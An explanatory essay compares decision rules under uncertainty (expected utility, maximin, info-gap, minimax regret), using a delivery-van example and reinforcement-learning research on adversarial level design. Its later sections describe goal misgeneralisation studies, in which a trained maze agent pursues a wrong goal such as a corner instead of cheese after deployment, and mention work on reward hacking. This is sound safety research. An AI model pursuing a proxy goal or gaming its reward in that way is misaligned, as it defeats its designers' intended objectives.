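Money pumps are less convincing as an argument for completeness. An agent that cannot rank two very different options can avoid being money-pumped by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, questions money-pump arguments more broadly, because they rely on hypothetical trades that may not resemble the agent's real decisions and assume that the agent will not notice what is happening.

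The independence condition creates a more direct problem for floors. Suppose Balanced is unavailable. The company considers only policies that average at least 40 in every environment, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. It then draws one of nine cards, one of which is marked. If it draws the marked card, it must choose between Fast and Cautious. Otherwise it runs Cautious.

Before the draw, the company should plan to run Fast if the marked card comes up. This plan averages exactly 40 if the map is wrong, so it meets the floor, and its expected score is about 50, compared with 45 for always running Cautious. But once the company has drawn the marked card, Fast fails the floor, so the company must switch to Cautious even though it has learned nothing new about the traffic or the map.

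Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, argued for expected utility by modelling decisions as trees, in which some branches are choices, some are chance events and some depend on an uncertain state of the world. He held that a choice at any point in a tree should depend only on the consequences still available there. An agent that meets this requirement in every tree must satisfy the independence axiom, and if its preferences are also continuous, it must maximise expected utility.

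Designers can avoid the inconsistency by applying the floor to each run instead of to the average. The company would then reject Fast both before and after the draw. But this floor violates continuity because it excludes any policy with even a tiny chance of a run below 40, and few real systems could meet that requirement.

### The complete class theorem

*Complete Class* presents a different result, the complete class theorem, as the best justification for expected utility. The theorem starts from the agreed principle that an agent should discard dominated policies. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that, under some weak conditions, an agent loses nothing by considering only policies that maximise expected utility under some prior, because for any other policy, one of these does at least as well in every environment.

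Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that the result is cleanest when there are finitely many environments. Every undominated policy then maximises expected utility under some prior. Conversely, a policy is undominated if it maximises expected utility under a prior that gives every environment a positive probability.

The proof is geometric. With two environments, an analyst can plot each policy as a point, with its score in one environment on the horizontal axis and in the other on the vertical axis. Randomising between policies adds the points between them, which produces a convex shape, one without dents. If a policy is undominated, no point in the shape improves on it. The analyst can therefore draw a straight line through the policy's point, with the shape on one side and all improvements on the other. The slope of the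 line gives the relative weights of the two environments, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into a prior. The policy has the highest expected utility under that prior. With more environments, a flat surface replaces the line.

*Complete Class* illustrates this with a policy that scores 2 in both environments. One alternative scores 1 in the first environment and 10 in the second, and another scores 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither alternative dominates the first policy, but tossing a coin between them gives an average of 5.5 in each environment. Without the coin toss, maximin selects the policy that scores 2, which is the only one that meets a floor of 2, but no prior over the environments gives that policy the highest expected score. If every run must meet the floor, however, the coin toss fails, because either alternative can score 1.

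The theorem helps much less with the choice between Fast, Balanced and Cautious. If the probabilities of normal traffic and snow stay in their 80 to 15 ratio, Fast is best when the probability of a wrong map is below about 0.38, Balanced is best from there to about 0.88, and Cautious is best above that, so none of the three is dominated. A company that chooses Balanced because of a performance floor acts like an expected utility maximiser with a more pessimistic prior. The theorem does not show that the company holds that prior, or that it ought to use a different one.

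It causes more trouble for a company that sets a separate floor for each decision. Suppose two depots each have a floor of 40, and each can hire a standby driver who adds 10 points if the map is wrong.

| Depot | Score with a correct map | Score with a wrong map | Cost of the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 35 | 4 |
| South | 60 | 45 | 2 |

North hires the driver because it needs one to reach its floor. South already meets its floor, and with only a 5 per cent chance of a wrong map the driver isn't worth 2 points, so South doesn't hire one. Together the depots score 106 with a correct map and 86 with a wrong one. If South had hired the driver instead of North, they would have scored 108 and 88. The company has wasted 2 points in both environments, unless it cares about North's floor for its own sake. Setting one floor for the combined score avoids this waste.

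The theorem also has conditions, which matter when the plausible set is infinite. Duanmu and Roy discuss estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Using the average of the data is undominated, but no ordinary prior makes it the best choice. It is only the limit of the best choices under increasingly wide priors. The statistician Charles Stein showed that such a limit can itself be dominated when there are several means to estimate. Other problems have no undominated policy. For example, a company that can cut its delays to any length above zero, but never to zero, can always improve on its current policy.

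Statisticians rule out such cases with technical assumptions. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) assumes that the set of randomised policies is compact, which roughly means that it contains the limits of its sequences, and that the expected loss does not jump upwards at a limit. A compact set of actions does not by itself guarantee a compact set of randomised policies. Even under both assumptions, some undominated policies may not maximise expected utility themselves, but only be limits of policies that do.

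Duanmu and Roy avoided most of these assumptions by allowing priors to assign infinitely small probabilities. They showed that a policy comes within an infinitely small distance of the best expected result under at least one such prior if and only if no rival beats it by a fixed margin in every environment. However, designers can't easily turn this result into a practical prior.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can score every result within each environment. An agent that cannot compare a late parcel with an injured driver violates this assumption.

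### Info-gap theory as a form of maximin

Critics of info-gap theory have mostly focused on its structure. Ben-Haim presented the theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich responded in 2007 by proving that its robustness model is an instance of Wald's maximin rule.

To express info-gap robustness as a maximin problem, Sniedovich starts from a general form of maximin, in which the set of possible states may depend on the decision:

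$$\max_{d} \; \min_{s \in S(d)} \; f(d,s)$$

He then defines each part of the formula as follows.

| Part of the maximin problem | What it represents in info-gap theory |
|---|---|
| Decision, $d$ | A policy $\pi$ together with an error size $h$ |
| State, $s$ | An environment $e$ |
| Possible states, $S(d)$ | The environments $U(h)$ within distance $h$ of the estimate |
| Payoff, $f(d,s)$ | $h$ if $V(\pi,e) \ge t$, and 0 otherwise |

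Take any policy and any error size $h$. If the policy reaches the floor in every environment in $U(h)$, its worst payoff is $h$. If it fails in even one of them, its worst payoff is 0. The best choice of $h$ is therefore the largest error at which the policy never fails, which is its info-gap robustness. Maximising over policies as well gives the info-gap choice:

$$\max_{\pi,\;h \ge 0} \; \min_{e \in U(h)} f\big((\pi,h),e\big) = \max_{\pi} \hat{h}(\pi,t)$$

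The company's established and experimental policies illustrate this with a floor of 60. At an error size of 10, the experimental policy guarantees exactly 60, so that pair of policy and error size has a payoff of 10. At an error size of 11, it guarantees only 56, so the payoff drops to 0. The established policy meets the floor at every error size up to 20, so the maximin solution is the established policy with an error size of 20.

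Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, extended the proof to any problem in which an agent maximises something subject to a condition that must hold in every environment. If the condition holds, the payoff is the quantity the agent wants to maximise. Otherwise, it is minus infinity. This covers the van company's plan to require 40 in every environment and then maximise expected utility. Fast has a worst payoff of minus infinity because it fails the requirement when the map is wrong. Balanced has a payoff of 66.35 in every environment and Cautious has 45, so maximin selects Balanced.

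The proof's generality limits its force as a criticism. If every policy meets the condition, the same construction turns ordinary expected utility maximisation into maximin, so fitting the maximin form is no evidence that a rule is too cautious. Sniedovich does refute the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, and his result lets info-gap users draw on decades of work on maximin.

### Whether the analysis stays too close to one estimate

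Sniedovich's separate objection about the estimate is more serious. Info-gap theorists offer their method for severe uncertainty, when the best estimate is likely to be poor. He argues that it makes no sense then to examine only the environments around that estimate.

He supports this with a second theorem, which shows that the robustness an info-gap analyst calculates does not depend on the full range of possible errors, as long as that range extends at least slightly beyond the largest error the best policy can tolerate. At a floor of 60, the van company would get the same answer whether its traffic estimate could be wrong by 25 units or 25,000.

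But the answer can depend heavily on the estimate. Sniedovich considers an investor who splits a sum between two assets and needs an average value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the info-gap solution is to put 60 per cent of the money in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, the solution is an even split. When the two estimates add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 raises that asset's recommended share from zero to 100 per cent. The investor therefore has little reason to trust the recommendation without good grounds for choosing one pair of estimates over another.

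In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich equated info-gap robustness with the *radius of stability*, an established measure of how far a system can move from a reference point before it stops meeting its requirements. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), Sniedovich called this measure "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and the analyst has no information about likelihoods.

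Ben-Haim replied in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, arguing in part that there may be no meaningful worst case to plan for. Scientists disagree about long-range climate models, for example, and may not be able to say how large the models' errors could be. Planning for everything the laws of science allow would be uselessly cautious.

He adds that a worst-case analyst asks how bad things could get, while an info-gap analyst asks how wrong the models could be before the result becomes unacceptable.

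Both points answer the suggestion that info-gap theory is just ordinary worst-case planning. At a floor of 76, for instance, an info-gap analyst prefers the experimental policy, while an ordinary maximin analyst who allows for errors of up to 20 prefers the established policy, which guarantees 60 points instead of 20. But neither point refutes Sniedovich's proof, because two methods can share a mathematical form and still give different advice, and the proof requires a worst environment only within each set $U(h)$, not over all possible errors.

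Ben-Haim answers the charge about the estimate separately, by denying that info-gap theory is inherently local. He accepts that the analyst can be confident only near the models when a policy's robustness is small, but argues that the analyst can be confident over a wide range when it is large.

This is only a partial answer, because Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge what counts as large. A tolerance of 20 is reassuring if traffic estimates are rarely wrong by more than 10, but not if they are often wrong by 100. That judgement requires some knowledge of the likely size of the error, without which the analyst cannot tell whether the analysis covers enough. Sniedovich therefore seems to be right about the most severe cases. Info-gap analysis is easier to defend where past forecasts give a rough idea of the likely errors but not a full probability distribution.

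### Hidden probabilities

A different criticism of the counting floor is that it relies on hidden equal probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about their own measure. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, they wanted to judge an early decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans it leaves open. If there are 12 acceptable plans for a delivery network and one depot site leaves 9 of them open, its robustness is 0.75.

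For a counting floor with $n$ equally likely environments, and a utility of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a policy's expected utility is

$$\sum_{e \in E} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{1}[V(\pi,e) \ge t] = \frac{\text{number of environments in which } \pi \text{ passes}}{n}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. At a floor of 50, Fast and Balanced each score 2/3 and Cautious scores 0. The policy with the highest count always has the highest expected utility of this kind, so the two rules are equivalent.

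Equal probabilities are hard to justify because they depend on how the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose one policy passes in normal traffic and snow, and another passes only with a wrong map. The first wins by two environments to one. If the designers then split "wrong map" into missing roads, wrong addresses and wrong one-way streets, the second wins by three to two, although nothing about the world has changed. Sniedovich also points out that no uniform distribution exists over the whole real line. A designer whose environments vary along an unlimited scale therefore cannot assign them equal probabilities.

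Counting priors instead of environments does not obviously help. Starr was open about using probabilities in his version, which measures the chance that a randomly drawn prior will favour each policy. These are second-order probabilities, meaning probabilities about which probabilities are correct. Savage argued that they collapse into ordinary ones. If an agent gives weight $w_i$ to each prior $p_i$, its overall probability for an event $H$ is

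$$P(H) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(H)$$

Giving the two pilot studies equal weight makes the company's probability of a wrong map 0.325, the same figure that Broome's advice produced, so the company does have a single prior.

This argument does not make robust satisficing identical to expected utility. At a floor of 40, Balanced has a good enough expected score under both studies, and Fast has one under only one study. A company that counts priors therefore still chooses Balanced, although Fast has the higher expected utility at 0.325. But the argument removes much of the reason for counting priors, because people who reject a single prior cannot rely on weights that combine several priors into one.

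Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply to Savage's argument. A probability measure applies to a *sample space*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and a set of priors need not be a sample space. The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the right response is an equally imprecise opinion. On his view, the whole set of priors represents that opinion, and no single member is the correct one. The size of part of the set is then not a probability, so Savage's argument does not apply.

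Mogensen and Thorstad note that researchers in the field weaken this reply when they describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one probability is correct. The van company faces the same difficulty. If maps of its city fail at a fixed rate that the designers do not know, exactly one value of that rate is right, and the possible values form a sample space. The reply works better for one-off events with no underlying rate.

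The defence against the charge of hidden probability is much weaker for sets of environments. The map is either wrong or it isn't, and exactly one complete description of the situation is true. The environments therefore form a sample space, and equal weights on them behave just like equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge harder to answer here, and Robust Decision Making is more commonly used with sets of environments.

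### Which criticisms apply to a strict floor

A strict floor avoids the problem of equal probabilities because it does not add up results across environments. On the pass-or-fail scale, a policy that passes everywhere has an expected utility of 1 under any prior, and a policy that fails somewhere has less than 1 under any prior that gives every environment some probability. Designers can therefore identify the policies that meet a strict floor without choosing between an equal prior and an unequal one. Splitting "wrong map" into three identical cases does not change which policies pass. The designers still have to decide which environments to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

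| Criticism | Strict floor | Counting environments | Counting priors | Info-gap theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is an instance of maximin | Applies | Applies only trivially | Applies only trivially | Applies |
| It examines only the area around one estimate | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| It relies on hidden equal probabilities | Does not apply | Applies | Disputed | Does not apply |

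Info-gap theory avoids implicitly assigning equal probabilities to environments because the analyst ranks policies by the size of error they tolerate, without counting environments. The analyst still has to choose how to measure the size of an error, and a different measure can change the ranking.

The strict floor keeps its advantage only while at least one policy passes. If the van company's designers set the floor at 50 and fall back on counting the environments where each policy meets it, they again give normal traffic and a wrong map equal weight, even though they estimate that normal traffic is sixteen times as likely.

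## The case for minimising the largest regret

The van company's designers never have to fall back on counting environments if they minimise the largest regret, because regret compares each score only with what is achievable in the same environment. If a policy's largest regret is $r$, then

$$V(\pi,e) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',e) - r \quad \text{for every } e \in E$$

A limit on regret also sets a performance floor, but the floor differs between environments. Balanced has a largest regret of 30, which guarantees at least 70 in normal traffic, 30 in snow and 15 with a wrong map.

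A moving floor is most useful when no policy can do well in one of the environments. Suppose the designers add a flood that closes every road, so that every policy scores 0. No policy can now meet a fixed floor of 40, and all three tie under maximin because they have the same worst score. Each policy's regret in the flood is 0, however, because no policy could have done better there. The largest regrets therefore do not change, and Balanced still ranks first. The flood doesn't change the ranking by expected utility either, but that ranking requires a prior.

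With four environments, the designers could easily delete the flood from the plausible set. But a computer can generate millions of training environments for an AI system, and nobody can check which of them are hopeless.

### Training against an adversary

In reinforcement learning, designers often train an agent on many *levels*, or versions of an environment, such as different maze layouts. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) showed that common ways of choosing these levels correspond to classical decision rules. Designers who pick levels at random (*domain randomisation*) in effect treat all levels as equally likely. Designers who train an adversary to build levels in which the agent scores as little as possible are applying maximin. That adversary can succeed by building mazes with no route to the goal,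 from which the agent learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues proposed an adversary that maximises regret instead. Their method, PAIRED, uses a second agent to estimate the achievable score. The adversary builds a maze, both agents try to solve it, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. An impossible maze gives it no reward, because both agents score 0. It does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary has an incentive to choose the easiest maze that the first agent still fails. The mazes therefore become harder as that agent improves.

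In tests on unfamiliar mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED solved one difficult maze in 40 per cent of trials and another in 18 per cent. Agents trained against the score-minimising adversary solved the same mazes in 10 and 0 per cent of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, the score-minimising adversary drove the agent's reward to zero once the researchers stopped limiting the adversary's strength.

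Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimax regret finds reliable policies when success is clearly defined. Their proof assumes that every result is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does so too. This is because such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, and failing where success is possible produces a regret at least as large as the gap.

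The case for minimax regret rests partly on examples in which the other rules fail. In one example, the first policy scores 0 in both environments, and the second scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is one point higher. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

In the other example, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. Five risky policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and the environment where they score 0 is different for each. Whatever the prior, at least one risky policy has an expected score of 80 or more, so maximising expected utility never selects the policy that always succeeds. Minimax regret selects it because its largest regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100.

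This second example is less convincing. If only success matters, the designers should give every success a utility of 1 and every failure 0, and maximising expected utility then also selects the reliable policy. Minimax regret, moreover, no longer selects the reliable policy if the designers can randomise. Picking one of the five risky policies at random, with equal probability, averages 80 in every environment, so its largest expected regret is only 20, although it fails in one run out of five.

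PAIRED's first agent follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and if the adversary and second agent are also jointly doing as well as they can. Training may never meet these conditions. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced a widely used alternative that stores and replays levels, and its guarantee has a similar condition.

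### Goal misgeneralisation

Dennis and colleagues wanted agents that keep their skills in new environments. But such an agent can still pursue the wrong goal, a failure that Lauro Langosco and colleagues named *goal misgeneralisation* in 2022.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether regret-based training could prevent goal misgeneralization. Their main example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner earns almost as much reward as one that has learned to find the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the first mouse runs efficiently to the corner and ignores the cheese.

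Training can correct this mistake only in *revealing levels*, where the two goals lead to different behaviour. When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese, so the level is not revealing. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are revealing.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco's definition requires a misgeneralising agent to earn low reward but never says how low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to set the threshold. For a chosen number $C$, they count a level as revealing if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the right one.

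### Why rare mistakes survive ordinary training

Two theorems compare training for a high average score with training for a small largest regret. Both assume that training finds a policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one, where scores run from 0 to 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of revealing levels in training and $\beta$ the share after deployment.

The first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score in training, pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the right goal.

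For example, suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are revealing and the tolerance is 2 per cent. A mouse that always runs to the corner performs perfectly in the other 99 per cent. It can lose at most 1 point in each revealing level, so ignoring the cheese lowers its average score by at most 0.01. This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training can stop without correcting the mistake. If every level after deployment is revealing, the same mouse may never collect the cheese and can lose the full point in every level.

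The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether a mouse trained in practice runs to the corner or looks for cheese depends on which habit it learns more easily.

According to the second theorem, a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible value also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average after deployment, for any mix of levels in the training set. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the smallest possible value of the largest regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that value has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most 0.02. The mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret close to 1 when the cheese is within easy reach elsewhere, so minimising the largest regret rules out its policy however rare such levels are.

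An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee gradually. If the adversary can always find levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the largest, and training brings the policy within 0.02 of the best response, the policy scores within 0.07 of the best possible average.

Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average under every mix of levels must have a largest regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Designers who want protection against every change in the mix therefore need a minimax-regret policy, though they might find one by another method.

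A mouse trained to maximise expected utility would perform optimally in every level, and so find the cheese, if every level had some chance of appearing in training and training found the exact maximum. The danger comes from stopping slightly short of that maximum. Designers can reduce it by including more levels that reveal when the agent has learned the wrong goal, but to choose those levels deliberately, they need to know which wrong goal it might learn. A regret-maximising adversary does not need this information, because it looks for any level in which the agent performs much worse than it could.

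The theorems also allow both kinds of training the same error, which favours minimax regret. A policy within 0.02 of the best average can neglect rare levels, but one within 0.02 of the lowest achievable maximum regret must do well in every level. Meeting the second standard is probably much harder, so the case for using regret in practice depends on experiments.

### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds, each a maze of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls.

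| World | Intended goal | Wrong goal that training may produce | Share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys, even when there are more than enough | About 10% |

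In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses up one key for each chest it opens. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests reveal whether the mouse values keys for their own sake, because such a mouse wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent as comparisons, and tested each trained agent on revealing levels. They compared three training methods:

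- *Domain randomisation* draws new levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to maximise its average score.
- *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those.
- *ACCEL* works like PLR but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

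PLR and ACCEL both need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from its highest score there so far. The exact version subtracts that average from the best possible score, which a separate program calculates from the maze. Such a program is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

Domain randomisation failed until the share of revealing levels reached the values in the table. The failing agents still did well in ordinary levels and successfully pursued the wrong goal in revealing ones, so the failures were goal misgeneralisation rather than general incompetence. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, including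 one revealing level in 100,000.

Regret-based training took about twice as long because the agent had to play extra levels to estimate regret, but more time alone would not have brought domain randomisation to the same performance. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps gradually stopped misgeneralising when 0.1 per cent of training levels were revealing. With smaller shares, they still did worse than most regret-based agents did after 200 million steps.

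The results were much less encouraging with the practical estimate of regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL using this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely achieves a high score by chance in a level with only three chests, so its best score so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible score, and the level appears to have low regret. ACCEL then fills its store with copies of less useful levels. Its flexibility helps when the estimates are accurate but makes biased estimates more damaging.

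Even where regret-based training worked, some of the trained agents had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, these agents failed to collect it in some places. The advantage over ordinary training also depends on how conspicuous the wrong goal is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally represents the dish six times and the cheese once. When the researchers represented each once, domain randomisation was fairly robust too.

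Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that looked for levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored were impossible, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. This is good evidence that unsolvable environments can ruin worst-case training, although designers who can limit their list to solvable environments would not face this problem.

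### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the reward to be correct in the revealing levels. If the designers' reward also favours the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, a regret-maximising adversary will reinforce the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tries to relax the assumption of a correct reward by training against a set of plausible rewards.

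The adversary must also be able to produce revealing levels. ACCEL could not prevent misgeneralisation when the training data contained none and its edits could not create any. When its edits could move the cheese to any square, it succeeded even without revealing levels in the original data. The designers did not need to guess that the mouse would learn to go to the corner, but they did need to include levels with the cheese anywhere, so that the set of possible levels was broad enough to expose the mistake.

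That is easy in a small maze but hard for a system that works with people, companies and software. The researchers argue that the method should improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or inventing rare levels with high regret. This is plausible if the adversary can simulate the situations that matter, but experiments with a mouse in a grid are little evidence of whether it could.

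### Estimating what was achievable

Research on regret-based training in 2026 has focused largely on estimating regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains why common estimates miss the hardest levels. One estimate gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, but the agent usually does worse on hard levels. Another relies on the agent's best score so far, which is low in any level the agent has never solved. Both therefore tend to favour levels the agent already solves often.

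One example is a maze in which a locked door may block the route to the goal. In most random mazes, the agent can go around the door and ignore the key. It most needs to practise on the few mazes that require the key.

Their new estimate uses the agent's predictions of its own future score. Suppose an agent averages 0.2 in a maze but once reaches a position from which it would average 0.8. If the maze is deterministic, a better policy could repeat the steps to that position and average at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.6. The estimate works even if the agent has never achieved a high score in that maze. In their experiments, it improved every regret-based method they tested. They combined it with a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, and the combination had its largest advantage in large mazes.

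The calculation assumes that the agent's predictions are accurate. If they are too optimistic, an impossible maze can appear to have high regret, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. That is reasonable for teaching skills but could be a problem for detecting goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always ignores the cheese never solves the levels that would reveal its wrong goal, so the method would treat those levels as impossible and discard them.

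Other estimates of regret also have drawbacks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one method trains a new agent to find the best policy for every level it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation when learning is slow. It also finds that PAIRED can estimate regret badly because its second agent may receive no useful learning signal.

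Some researchers have stopped using regret to choose levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by *learnability*, which is $p(1-p)$ for an agent that solves a level with probability $p$. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds, so it could also miss a revealing level in which the mouse always ignores the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their study, nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

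### Regret that nobody can reduce

The second theorem assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze. If an agent lacks information it needs, even the best policy may have high regret in some levels. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing those levels even though the agent can learn nothing more from them, and better estimates of regret would make this problem worse.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent cannot see which. It scores 1 if it guesses correctly and −1 if it guesses wrong, so its best possible average is 0. A policy that went to the correct arm would score 1, so the agent's regret is 1. In an ordinary maze, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9, even an agent that never moves has a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary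 therefore always chooses T-shaped mazes, and an agent that cannot solve any ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret.

Beukman and colleagues found the same effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In others it must guess, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing at random in those levels has a regret of about 19.7, while always choosing a wrong lever when the correct one is visible has a regret of 2. An agent trained with PLR and exact regret practised almost entirely on the guessing levels, and then chose more or less at random even when it could see the correct lever.

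Their solution is to apply minimax regret repeatedly. The designers first find a minimax-regret policy and fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret levels. They then minimise the largest regret over the remaining levels without changing that behaviour, and continue until they have covered every level. The original guarantee still holds at each stage. An approximate version chose the correct lever every time the answer was visible and did much better than standard methods in simulated walking tasks.

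Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove. They acknowledge that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate estimates of regret kept the adversary from concentrating on levels where it occurs. But real systems often lack important information, and more accurate estimates would make the problem more common.

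Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their second theorem for this case. After deployment, the policy may now fall short by as much as $\varepsilon$ plus the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels, minus the unavoidable regret in the levels that occur. If the agent trains on both T-shaped and ordinary mazes but meets only ordinary ones after deployment, the difference between the two regrets is 1. No score in ordinary mazes exceeds 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

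*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* identifies a related problem that arises when an agent cannot see everything. The agent's best action may depend on how common different conditions really are, but an adversary changes those frequencies during training. For example, the right speed for a van on a road that may have invisible ice depends on how often ice occurs. If an adversary puts ice on half the roads in training, the van may learn to drive too slowly. This is a reason to maximise expected utility instead when designers know the true frequencies.

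### When every option is terrible

Critics of minimax regret can object that it ignores how bad a result is in absolute terms. Suppose a landslide could bury vans on mountain roads, giving Fast a score of −500, Balanced −490 and Cautious −495. The regrets in the landslide are only 10, 0 and 5, so each policy's largest regret across all the environments stays the same. Balanced still wins with 30, even though its drivers may die. With a fixed floor of 40, no policy passes, and the designers learn that they do not yet have an acceptable system.

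A defender can answer that if the landslide is equally disastrous under every option the company is considering, no choice of rule would help there, and it makes sense to choose on the basis of the other environments. The mistake is to leave out the option of keeping the vans in the depot.

Suppose the company can also keep its vans in the depot, which scores 0 everywhere. The largest regret for this option is 100, in normal traffic. The other three policies now have regrets of 490 or more in the landslide, because the company could have avoided the loss. Keeping the vans in the depot is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

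So the reply works if the designers include a safe fallback, such as shutting the system down or handing control to a person. But minimax regret then keeps the vans in the depot even if the chance of a landslide is one in ten million, because the rule does not use probabilities. It can be as cautious as maximin when one environment carries a risk of disaster that the system can avoid.

Designers can also combine the two standards by rejecting every policy that fails a fixed floor and then minimising the largest regret among the rest. In the original van example, a floor of 40 removes Fast, and minimax regret selects Balanced over Cautious. This keeps an absolute limit on harm and lets designers choose among the remaining policies without assigning probabilities. However, hopeless environments become a problem again, because if a flood makes every policy score 0, no policy meets the floor.

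### Options that nobody chooses

In the depot example, adding an option changed the company's decision, which is reasonable because the company chose that option. But adding an option can also change the decision when the company rejects that option. Suppose an engineer adds a policy called Specialist, which ignores the map and relies on drivers' local knowledge. It scores 0 in normal traffic, 60 in snow and 100 with a wrong map.

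| Policy | Regret in normal traffic | Regret in snow | Regret with a wrong map | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced | 30 | 5 | 58 | 58 |
| Cautious | 55 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| Specialist | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret selected Balanced before the engineer added Specialist. It now selects Cautious, although the scores of Balanced and Cautious have not changed and the company does not use Specialist. Decision theorists call this a failure of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Adding Specialist does not change which policy expected utility or maximin selects, or which of the original policies pass a fixed floor. Under minimax regret, an engineer who prefers Cautious could add Specialist just to influence the decision.

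Defenders can reply that Specialist is relevant because it shows that a policy can score 100 when the map is wrong. Balanced looked nearly perfect in that environment when the best available score was 45, and it now looks poor. But unless the company knew in advance that the map was wrong, it could get that 100 only by accepting a score of 0 in normal traffic. Comparing Balanced with Specialist only in the wrong-map environment holds Balanced to a standard that no policy can meet across all three environments.

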